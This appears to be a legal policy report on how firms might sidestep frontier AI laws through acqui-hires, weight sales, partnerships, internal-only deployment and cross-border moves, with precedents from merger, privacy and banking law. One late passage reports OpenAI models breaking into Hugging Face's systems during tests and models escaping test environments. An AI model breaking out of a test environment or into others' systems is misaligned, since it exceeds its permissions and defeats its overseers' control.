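The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with Inflection as a merger. Inflection had developed its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired several Inflection employees, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The CMA understood that the hires made up almost the whole team. Microsoft also paid for a licence to Inflection's intellectual property, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. It extended Inflection's credit and agreed to lend some of the former Inflection engineers back to the company for a transition period.

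The CMA could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection only if two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) explains that an enterprise is all or part of a business's activities, whichever legal entity carries them on. The Supreme Court had earlier distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a company could have acquired by hiring staff and buying equipment on the open market.

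Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. It said that the people it hired from Inflection had resigned and accepted its offers individually, that no minimum number had to accept, and that other employees had stayed or gone elsewhere. It said the licence protected the new hires from lawsuits for using what they knew. It also said that Inflection still owned its models and could sell them, and that the former Inflection staff were working on Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot.

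The CMA disagreed. It regarded the development team as the core of the business because chatbots and the models behind them go out of date quickly. Microsoft had acquired almost the whole team, and the licence allowed the team to keep working on the consumer products it had been planning at Inflection. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might count as a merger even if the hiring company acquired no other assets.

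To review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to show that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of a UK market. It measured their shares by web visits to chatbots in February 2024 and counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share. Inflection added no more than five percentage points to the combined share.

The CMA cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection on 4 September 2024. It found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few users, that Inflection hadn't been able to increase or keep them, and that competitors didn't see Pi's emotional style as much of a threat. Businesses that had considered licensing Inflection's models saw no advantage over more established suppliers. Germany's competition authority also concluded that year that the deal was a merger, but it had no jurisdiction because Inflection did too little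 business in Germany.

The ruling therefore established that British merger law can cover such deals, but it had little effect on Microsoft. The law does not cover every close relationship between AI companies. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) found that Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral did not qualify for investigation, and the CMA later decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

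### Mergers that companies no longer had to report

Small mergers avoid notification as licence-and-hire deals do, though because of their size rather than their form. Research on small mergers gives the best evidence of how companies react when a reporting duty disappears. In 2001 Congress raised the HSR threshold from $15 million to $50 million, which changed which mergers companies had to report in advance but not which mergers were legal.

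*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers newly exempted from reporting in 2001 with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after the change. A general boom or slump should affect both groups, so the difference between their changes isolates the effect of the exemption. For example, using invented numbers, if mergers between competitors rose from 100 to 140 a year in the exempt group and fell from 100 to 90 in the other, the estimated effect would be an increase of 50 a year.

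Antitrust investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to the reduced scrutiny. Companies had apparently been avoiding some mergers because they expected the agencies to investigate.

Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but objects to the word "stealth" because the study couldn't show that the additional mergers harmed anyone. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* later addressed this by studying American kidney dialysis clinics from 1996 to 2017, a period when large chains bought many small clinics. The agencies rarely stopped exempt acquisitions that they would probably have challenged if the chains had reported them, and patients' care got worse. The notification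 threshold is now about $134 million.

These results probably do not apply directly to AI laws, because a merger filing delays the deal and can lead an agency to block it, while a California transparency report does neither. They do fit the earlier calculation that companies have far more reason to restructure to avoid a delay than to avoid a duty to publish. They also suggest that a future AI law requiring approval before release would lead to many more unusual deals than the current laws do.

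### Why AI companies make these deals

There is little reason to think that the six deals were attempts to avoid frontier AI laws. Five came before California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the sixth involved a chip designer. Most of the buyers were already training very large models, so they would have duties under the new laws with or without the deals.

A licence-and-hire deal can bring a team's next model under heavier regulation. If Inflection's researchers had stayed and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, Inflection would have been an ordinary frontier developer under California law, with a few light duties. If they trained the same model at Microsoft, which had revenue of about $212 billion in 2023, California would require a published framework and risk assessments.

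The companies also had commercial reasons. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright would have brought no material benefit, since Microsoft had already built Copilot and did not want a second chatbot or Pi's users. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", though some indicated other motives, which the published decision blacks out. In such deals, founders of a struggling company get a large company's computing budget, and investors get some of their money back.

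A buyer can also avoid the company's lawsuits, though not always. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants, but not Google, which had hired both founders. Families also sued Character.AI after the deaths of young users. Some of them sued Google too, and both companies settled with them in January 2026.

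Companies may well have used licence-and-hire deals to avoid the delay and uncertainty of merger review, but that would be regulatory arbitrage of merger law rather than of frontier AI regulation. A sale of finished weights is a more plausible way around frontier AI regulation, because California's definitions leave more room for it.

### A buyer that has trained nothing

Suppose a laboratory trained a frontier model with 3 × 10^26 operations and had $80 million in revenue last year. It sells the weights and all rights in them to an investment company that has never trained a model.

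SB 53, in the copy that AGORA reproduces, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The buyer has done neither, so on the plain reading it can offer the model to the public without a transparency report and doesn't have to report an incident to the state. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to it either.

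Several other definitions depend on who the developer is. Catastrophic risk covers only what may result from "a frontier developer's" development, storage, use or deployment of a model. One type of critical safety incident involves a model that deceives "the frontier developer" to subvert its controls. If the model deceived its new owner in the same way, the event wouldn't fit that definition.

The seller's duties continue after the sale, but they don't help much. The seller is still a frontier developer because it "has trained" the model, and it must report incidents involving "its frontier models". However, it can argue that a model it has sold is no longer its own, and it probably wouldn't hear about an incident at the buyer.

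The sale itself may count as a deployment, since the seller makes the model available to a third party for use and copying. If the model is new, the seller would then have to produce a transparency report, but only the short version for smaller developers. A buyer that wanted the weights mainly for further development could argue that the seller has no such duty, because the statute excludes transfers for that purpose.

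The state would have a much better case if the buyer had agreed to purchase the model before the laboratory trained it. A company that orders a model, pays for the computing and receives the weights looks very much like a person who initiated the training. Real gaps are therefore mostly limited to buyers who appear after training has finished.

They are also limited to buyers who aren't already frontier developers. The transparency duty applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model", and it doesn't require that the same company trained the model. If Google bought an unreleased frontier model and put it on sale, it would probably have to publish the report. A buyer that trains the model further would become a frontier developer only if it used enough computing power itself, as in the earlier example of companies A and B.

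The EU AI Act is also unclear about whether the buyer of a model becomes its provider, because a provider must have developed the model, or had it developed, as well as marketed it. Someone who buys a finished model and rebrands it has done only the marketing. The seller may already be the provider if it released the model in Europe before the sale, but the Commission would then have to enforce the provider's duties against a company that no longer controls the model.

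Legislators had a good reason to regulate whoever trains a model rather than whoever holds it. If the rules covered every holder, a student running a downloaded open-weight model on a university server could owe incident reports to the state. A rule for buyers therefore has to distinguish a company that replaces the developer from a person who only has a copy.

### New York's transfer clause

According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, the original version of New York's RAISE Act treated the recipient of a frontier model as a "large developer" if the person transferring it gave up full intellectual property rights, including the right to resell the model, and kept none of them. The recipient then took on all of a large developer's responsibilities under the act, however little it had spent on computing. An investment company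 that acquired a model this way would have had to publish a safety protocol.

The clause, in the wording that Baker McKenzie reports, covers any "person", so a commercial seller would have triggered it as well as a university. Lawmakers placed it beside the exemption for academic research, and National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) presents it as a limit on that exemption, meaning that a university loses its protection if it later transfers the intellectual property to a commercial company.

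The clause was easy to avoid because it applied only if the seller gave up all its rights to the model. If a laboratory had sold its model but kept the right to use it in research, the buyer would not have become a developer. Licence-and-hire deals would also have fallen outside the clause, because the licensor keeps ownership.

The New York State Senate's text shows that the 2026 amendments repealed and replaced the whole article. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* set out the new definitions, which depend on training and revenue and no longer make a buyer a developer. A narrower rule about models that leave a university could still fit in the new article's separate section of exceptions.

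Restoring the old sentence would not fully close the gap, because a company formed to buy the weights would have no revenue from the previous year. Unless it had a large affiliate, it would start as an ordinary frontier developer with few duties.

The amended act requires large frontier developers to file a statement listing certain owners. The state might learn from it who owns a seller, but the requirement wouldn't make the buyer a developer.

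### Inheriting the seller's liabilities

Under a general legal doctrine called successor liability, a buyer is sometimes responsible for the seller's past conduct. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets usually doesn't take on the seller's liabilities. Courts make exceptions if the buyer agreed to take them on, if the deal was really a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the parties arranged the sale to escape the liabilities. California added another exception in 1977, when its Supreme Court held that a company that had taken over a ladder manufacturer's business could be liable for an injury from a ladder the earlier company had made.

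These exceptions would help a state recover an unpaid penalty. If the laboratory had lied about its model's risks and then sold everything to a company with the same owners, the Attorney General could ask a court to make the new company pay. The exceptions do much less to regulate the buyer's future conduct, because inheriting a $1 million penalty doesn't make the buyer a person who trained a model. A court that treated the buyer as a mere continuation of the seller might also regard both as the same developer, but that argument is unlikely to succeed against an unrelated buyer of the weights.

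Bankruptcy weakens successor liability further. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt company to sell its assets "free and clear" of many claims against it. General Motors sold its business this way in July 2009 to a new company, New GM. When Texas later sued New GM over its collection of drivers' data, New GM asked the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York to stop the state from using the old company's conduct against the new one.

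Some obligations pass to the buyer because the seller promised its customers they would. In the case of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that every version of the company's privacy statement since 2007 had told customers that its requirements would also bind a purchaser. A developer could make a similar promise in its published safety framework, though no law requires it to.

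Courts have little experience with sales of AI models in bankruptcy. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues point out that the drafters of the bankruptcy code did not have assets such as fine-tuned model parameters in mind, so judges will have to apply old rules to them.

### The Character.AI auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, about two years after its founders left for Google. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell substantially all its assets free and clear of claims, as far as the law allowed. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The company needed another buyer for its app, brand, models and user data.

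On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as its initial bidder for them, at $10 million plus some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the bidder had been formed in Delaware the day before. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge refused. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company then named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

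The signed agreement limited what the buyer would inherit. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" with the chatbots before closing. The order also had to let the buyer receive users' chats without asking for their consent again, and could not impose obligations that the buyer had not accepted. Character.AI's promises about privacy consents and age checks expired at closing.

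In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI and its data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract the company filed in November contained none of them. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) put the number of US accounts at more than 21 million, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. By then, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale.

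Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep running the platform and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states had asked for at least that exclusion, so their objection seems to have had some effect. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete it at the end of the month.

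The states also argued that the company cannot transfer the platform without the safeguards in consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. Even if the judge rejects that argument, those laws will apply to the buyer's own conduct. California's companion-chatbot law covers an "operator", meaning a person who makes such a service available to users in the state. Smirks and Pangs will be an operator once it runs the app, even though it has never trained a model.

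Character.AI's models are probably too small to count as frontier models. But even if one of them had taken 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the buyer would have to give users the protections in the chatbot law from the first day, while having no obligations to the state under SB 53.

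## Partnerships that divide training, ownership and release

Partners can divide a developer's work among themselves before training starts. One company can pay for the computing, a second can run the training, and a joint venture can own the weights. Another partner can then release the model under its own brand or use it only internally. Frontier AI laws mostly assume that a single company does all of this, so the partners' contracts can determine which of them has legal duties, and sometimes whether any of them does.

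### Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-documented partnership of this kind is between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. OpenAI designed and trained the models, largely with Microsoft's money and computers. Microsoft got a licence to the technology, sold access to the models through its cloud service and built them into its search engine and office software.

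The CMA took 15 months to decide whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of it, and a controlling interest. An investor that moves up a level creates a new merger, which the CMA can review. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not reached de facto control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft's computing, so there was no recent change to investigate. The CMA added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no concerns.

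Staff at the FTC studied the same partnership, along with Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. They reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received significant equity and revenue-sharing rights. Some had also negotiated rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff raised concerns about competition but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

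In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced terms under which Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's reorganised business and kept rights to its models and products until 2032, while a nonprofit foundation appointed the board. If that stake carries ordinary votes, it exceeds the 25% threshold for control in US bank law. Under a test based on the power to direct management, Microsoft probably does not control OpenAI. The choice of test doesn't affect OpenAI's duties in California, because its own revenue is far above $500 million, but it could change the duties of a smaller laboratory with a similar contract.

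The partnership began years before any frontier AI law, so it can't have been meant to avoid one. But it shows that a company can pay for much of a model's training and sell the model without training it itself.

### Uber, Airbnb and the role of an intermediary

Uber described itself as a technology company whose app connected independent drivers with passengers. In 2014 a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona sued it for unfair competition, because neither Uber nor its drivers had taxi licences. EU law restricted what Spain could demand of Uber if it provided only an online service, but Spain could require a licence if Uber provided transport.

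The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that Uber's service was a transport service, for two main reasons. Without the app, the non-professional drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have found them. Uber also had decisive influence over the terms. It set at least the maximum fare, collected the money before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers for poor conduct or unsuitable cars.

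Two years later, Airbnb made a similar argument and won. A French hotel and tourism association had complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without the licence that French law requires. The court held in December 2019 that Airbnb provided an online service separate from the accommodation. Hosts and guests could find each other in other ways, such as through agents and classified advertisements, and Airbnb neither set nor capped the rent. France had also failed to notify the European Commission of its licensing rule, so it could not enforce the rule against Airbnb.

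Both companies called themselves intermediaries, but the court judged them by how much each controlled. Applied to AI, this reasoning would make it hard for a company to present itself as a mere investor or distributor if it chose a model's design, decided when training would start and set the terms of release. A partner could follow Airbnb's example and leave those decisions to the laboratory, but it would then have little say over a model it had paid for.

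### Processors and controllers

European privacy law divides companies that handle personal data into controllers, which decide why and how to use the data, and processors, which act on a controller's instructions. Controllers have most of the duties, including telling people what happens to their data. A company that sells software to other organisations therefore has a reason to call itself a processor.

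Yew and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which, when asked about its duty to inform students, argued that their school was the data controller. Schools are poorly placed to explain what a supplier's software does, so students risked getting no explanation from either the school or the company. In October 2025, in a case about Microsoft's education software, Austria's data protection authority found that the company had tracked a pupil unlawfully and had not given her full access to her data.

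Regulators had rejected such an argument before. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, said it was only the banks' processor. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave the US Treasury data from its American centre in response to subpoenas. In 2006, the EU's privacy regulators concluded that SWIFT was a controller, because it had made decisions about the data that went beyond a processor's role.

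Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a processor that starts deciding the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing, regardless of its contract. Two companies can also be joint controllers. The frontier AI laws have no equivalent rule for a company that directs a training run through someone else.

### Lending under another bank's charter

In the United States, most states cap interest rates on consumer loans, but a bank may charge borrowers anywhere in the country the rate that its home state allows. Lenders without a bank charter don't have this right, so some have arranged for a bank in a permissive state to make the loans. The nonbank company finds the customers and runs the website, the bank issues the loan in its own name, and a few days later the company buys the loan or most of the income from it. The borrower's state can apply its cap only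 if the company, rather than the bank, is the "true lender".

Courts have disagreed about how to decide who the true lender is. CashCall, a California lender, offered loans in West Virginia through a bank in South Dakota. It bought the loans within days, took the losses and agreed to protect the bank from legal claims. In 2014 West Virginia's highest court upheld a ruling that CashCall was the true lender because it had the "predominant economic interest" in the loans. The same year, a federal court in Utah dismissed a challenge to a similar programme run by Bill Me Later, an online credit service, because the contract named a bank as the lender.

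The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, tried to settle the question in October 2020. Under its rule, a national bank was the true lender if the loan agreement named it as the lender or if it funded the loan. Companies could tell in advance who the lender would be, but any of them could meet the test by naming a national bank in the loan agreement. Congress repealed the rule in June 2021, which left the question to the states and the courts.

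The dispute is a close precedent for a commissioned training run, because the companies split one activity so that the partner subject to lighter rules would formally carry it out. A bank that made a loan and sold it three days later had almost nothing at stake in whether the borrower repaid. A laboratory that trains a model for a fee, at a customer's expense and risk, is in much the same position.

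### Who started the training

SB 53 covers anyone who initiated or carried out the training, so a company that orders a training run and the contractor that performs it could both be frontier developers, provided each used or intended to use enough computing power.

Suppose a technology company with $40 billion in revenue hires an independent laboratory that earned $80 million last year to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company pays $900 million for computing and a $50 million fee. It sets the specifications, receives all rights to the weights, and loses its money if the run fails.

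The laboratory is a frontier developer because it trained the model. The customer's lawyers could argue that only the laboratory used the computing power and that the customer bought the result. The state would have the stronger case, as it would against a buyer that orders weights in advance, because the customer commissioned the run and bore almost all the cost and risk. If the state lost, the only frontier developer would be the laboratory, an ordinary one with a few light duties, and nobody would have to publish a safety framework.

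The payment terms could also affect whether the laboratory counts as a large frontier developer, even if the people, the model and the cost stay the same. If the $900 million passes through its accounts as revenue, the laboratory earns at least $950 million that year and becomes a large frontier developer the following January. If the customer pays the cloud provider directly, the laboratory earns only the $50 million fee from the deal.

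The state's case weakens as the customer gives up influence. If ten companies each prepay $95 million for access to whatever the laboratory decides to train, none of them has clearly initiated the training. But the laboratory is then the developer, and the prepayments would probably count as revenue and make it a large developer a year later.

In a joint venture, the company that the partners create normally trains the model. Its owners may also have initiated the training, but approving the run at a board meeting might not be enough to show that they did. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about pollution at a chemical plant, the US Supreme Court held that a parent company does not become an operator of its subsidiary's plant merely because the two share directors. The parent is directly liable if it manages the plant's polluting activities itself. By analogy, an owner that signed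 the computing contract or sent its own engineers to run the training would be more likely to count as a developer than one that only voted for the run. New York could more easily treat the owners as a single developer, since its definition of a person includes a group acting in concert.

### Commissioned and rebranded models in Europe

European law is clearer about commissioned models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider can be a company that has a model developed for it. In the example above, the customer would be the provider if it sold the model in Europe, even though the laboratory did all the training.

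A rebranded model is different, because the laboratory trained it on its own account before the seller was involved. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that first supplies its model to another company on the EU market is the model's provider. A company that builds the model into a chatbot and sells it under a new name may be the provider of the resulting AI system, which is subject to separate rules, but it is not the provider of the model. The act has no rebranding rule for general-purpose models, though it has one for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Whoever puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes its provider, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.

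When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the consortium's coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself may be the provider. The Commission decides case by case. Partners could therefore try to appoint a coordinator with few staff and assets, but it could still be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the partners would still depend on it to keep the model on the European market.

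| Arrangement | Frontier developer in California | Provider of the model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A customer orders and pays for a run, then sells the model under its own name | The laboratory, and probably the customer | The customer |
| A laboratory trains a model at its own risk and a distributor in the EU rebrands it | The laboratory | The laboratory |
| A joint venture trains a model and its owners sell it | The joint venture, and any owner that directed the training | Usually the joint venture, or whoever coordinates the project |

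Partners can also use contracts to shift duties for AI systems. Yew and colleagues expect some providers to describe a system's intended purpose narrowly, so that a customer that uses it for something riskier becomes the provider instead. Customers who want to avoid this could adapt a system by rewriting its prompts instead of training it further, and argue that they had not modified it substantially. Neither tactic removes a developer's duties for the general-purpose model inside the system.

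### When sharing a model counts as deployment

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a developer's transparency report is due when it deploys a model, which means letting a third party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving a model to a single partner for use in the partner's products is therefore enough, even without a public launch.

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and revealed five weeks later, when OpenAI announced GPT-4, that Bing had been running on that model. If a law like SB 53 had covered GPT-4, OpenAI would have owed a report before Microsoft's launch instead of before its own. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had also tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022 without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

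Like a buyer of finished weights, a partner that has never trained a frontier model does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. The laboratory must publish its own report before handing the model over, and that report describes the uses and restrictions the laboratory intended. If the partner later changes the model substantially, neither has to publish a new report unless the laboratory deploys the changed version itself.

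SB 53's definition of deployment excludes sharing a model with a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This is sensible, because otherwise a laboratory would have to publish a report before letting outside experts test the model for dangerous capabilities. But the exclusion does not limit how long the sharing lasts or how many people have access.

Suppose a laboratory gives an unreleased model to a partner on 1 March, and 300 of the partner's engineers test it and report faults. On 1 June the partner opens it to 20,000 employees for everyday work, with a button for rating each answer. The public launch is on 1 November. The laboratory might claim that the ratings make the whole period an evaluation, so it owes no report until November. The state could answer that by June the main purpose was the partner's ordinary work. The state's reading seems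 better, since most commercial chatbots collect ratings and the laboratory's reading would let almost any of them count as a test. The exclusion also covers only work on the shared model, so it would not cover a partner using that model to build a successor or an unrelated product.

The statute doesn't define "third party", so it is less clear whether an affiliate counts as one. A sister company is a separate legal person, which supports treating it as a third party. But the statute also requires large developers to describe how they use "third parties" to assess catastrophic risk and to disclose the role of third-party evaluators. A reader of that disclosure would expect an outside evaluator, not a sister company. If the term means the same thing throughout the statute, an affiliate is not a third party, and its use of a model is internal use.

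On that reading, a group with 200,000 employees could give them all a new model without publishing anything, though a large developer would still have to assess the risks of internal use. On the other reading, it would have to publish a transparency report before any sister company used the model.

A laboratory that wants to stay below the revenue threshold must argue that its biggest investor doesn't control it and so is not an affiliate. But that makes the investor a third party, and letting its staff use the model is a deployment. So the laboratory can avoid either the heavier duties or the report required for deployment, but not both, unless it shared the model mainly for development or evaluation.

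### Models that partners use only internally

A company may never release its most capable model, because the model is worth more for the company's own work. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that developers often run such models with fewer safeguards than public ones. Some versions comply with any request, and some can access the company's code or start training runs. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code.

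SB 53 covers internal use, but only by large frontier developers. Their frameworks must explain how they manage the catastrophic risks of that use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. These developers must also review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. As Kwon and Casper note, the statute doesn't define "extensively", so a developer can decide for itself when a trial has become extensive use.

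Large developers can submit their internal-use risk summaries on a reasonable schedule other than every three months if they notify California's Office of Emergency Services in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The office receives no underlying test data and cannot independently check the summaries. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day. By March it may be much more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose.

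A partnership can avoid even this duty. A joint venture with five equal owners, none of which controls it, and no revenue in the preceding year is again an ordinary frontier developer, so it doesn't have to send summaries. Its owners use the model in their own businesses but did not train it, so they don't have to send summaries either, unless the state can show that they initiated the training. The venture would have to produce a short transparency report when it first gave the owners the model to use. The report would list the model's intended uses but contain no assessment of its risks.

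European law has no explicit rule on internal use, and lawyers disagree about how much the AI Act covers. The law firm Weil says in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that the act generally doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally, provided the model isn't essential for providing a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights. Those conditions come from Recital 97 of the act. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company places a model on the market if it uses it for internal processes that are essential to serving third parties or that affect people's rights in the EU.

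The two descriptions are nearly the same test, so the outcome depends on what "essential" means. A model that summarises meeting notes is probably outside the act. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products looks essential to providing them. A model that only helps researchers design the next model is harder to classify, since the product it contributes to may be a year away.

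Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the act covers most internal deployment. The act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, but it applies to general-purpose models only once they are on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A company usually has to connect a model to tools, files and permissions to get useful work from it, which turns the model into a system.

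The two main objections are that the act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and that it doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. Pistillo reads the first exemption narrowly, because the recitals distinguish scientific from product-oriented research, and a company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is doing the latter. On this view, the second exemption ends when the company starts to rely on the system for its own work. The argument is persuasive about systems, but for models it has to overcome the sentence in Recital 97 that exempts those used for purely internal processes. It also relies on a recital to widen the act's scope, which a court might not accept.

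In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that OpenAI found an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of security incidents during their cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By October the EU was investigating both companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape a test environment. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be.

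California's definitions might not cover such an incident either. A break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is a critical safety incident only if the model deceived its developer to evade controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

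Dividing training and ownership between companies makes it harder to argue that a model used only internally falls outside the EU's AI Act. A company that trains a model and uses it only in its own offices can claim that it has not supplied it to anyone. If a joint venture trains the model and gives it to an owner in the EU, one company has supplied it to another in the course of business, which the Commission's guidelines treat as placing it on the market. The venture would then be a provider, with the full systemic-risk duties if training took more than 10^25 operations, even if the public never used the model.

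## Moving companies, contracts and users across borders

A developer could have its headquarters in Texas, train its models in Norway, sign European customers through an Irish subsidiary and sell in 150 countries. It can change any one of these without changing the others. Changing which subsidiary signs the terms of service takes a few weeks of legal work. Moving a training run means finding chips and electricity elsewhere, moving the company may mean losing researchers who won't relocate, and giving up customers means losing their revenue.

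How a company can avoid a law by moving depends on how the law decides whom it covers. If it covers companies established in a territory, a new headquarters or a different subsidiary may be enough. If it covers activities there, such as training a model, the company has to carry them out elsewhere. If it covers products sold there, the company has to stop selling them there. Banks and social networks have tried these moves more often than AI developers have.

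### Deutsche Bank's American holding company

Deutsche Bank ran most of its American business through a company called Taunus, which owned an investment bank and a much smaller deposit-taking bank. Owning the deposit-taking bank made Taunus a bank holding company. According to The Local's *Deutsche Bank plans restructuring to dodge US regulations* (2011), the Federal Reserve had for about a decade exempted such companies from American capital requirements if their foreign parents were financially healthy. The Dodd-Frank Act ended this exemption from July 2015, and Taunus would have needed billions of dollars in new capital.

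Deutsche Bank gave up the bank holding company status of its US unit, Taunus, on 1 February 2012, according to Reuters' *Deutsche Bank changes legal status of US unit*. To do this, it moved the deposit-taking bank out from under Taunus. Yield PRO reported that Taunus had about $354 billion in assets at the end of 2011 and a staff of 8,652. The business that remained under the holding company rules had only about $18 billion in deposits, according to Institutional Investor's *Deutsche plans U.S. unit overhaul*. The investment bank carried on as before. Barclays had already made a similar change, which The Local reported had erased a capital shortfall that may have exceeded $12 billion.

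Gandel (2012), in *European banks try to get around Dodd-Frank*, objected that foreign banks might remain eligible for American bailouts without following the rules meant to prevent them. A banking source quoted in Risk.net's *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement* argued that the holding company would have had no use for the extra billions. The source had a point, because the parent in Frankfurt already held capital against the whole group's business. But in a crisis, the parent or the German authorities might not have sent that capital to New York.

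In response, the Federal Reserve proposed a rule in December 2012 and adopted it in February 2014. A foreign bank with at least $50 billion of American assets outside its branches had to put its American subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company by July 2016. That company had to meet American capital requirements whether or not it owned a bank, so separating the two businesses no longer helped. Since the Dodd-Frank requirement would have applied to Taunus only from July 2015, the reorganisation seems to have gained Deutsche Bank about a year. In 2018 the Federal Reserve rejected the new holding company's capital plan.

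The $50 billion test left out branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself and not separate companies. Some foreign banks then moved business into their branches, according to another Risk.net article, *Regulatory arbitrage*.

### Swaps without a guarantee

In an interest rate swap, two parties exchange payments, usually a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to report swaps, put common types through clearing houses and trade them on open electronic platforms. American banks arranged many of their swaps through affiliates in London. In July 2013, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued guidance that used a parent company's guarantee as a test of whether American rules applied to those affiliates' trades (CFTC, 2013).

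According to Levinson (2015), in *Reuters Special Report*, New York parent companies guaranteed nearly all such swaps at the time. But the guidance counted only "explicit" promises of support, so banks asked their clients to sign new contracts without the guarantee. By mid-2014 the five largest American banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts, by one lawyer's estimate. Their monthly trading with other dealers in euro interest rate swaps appeared to fall from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. They were still trading as much as before, but the data now classed their London affiliates as European banks.

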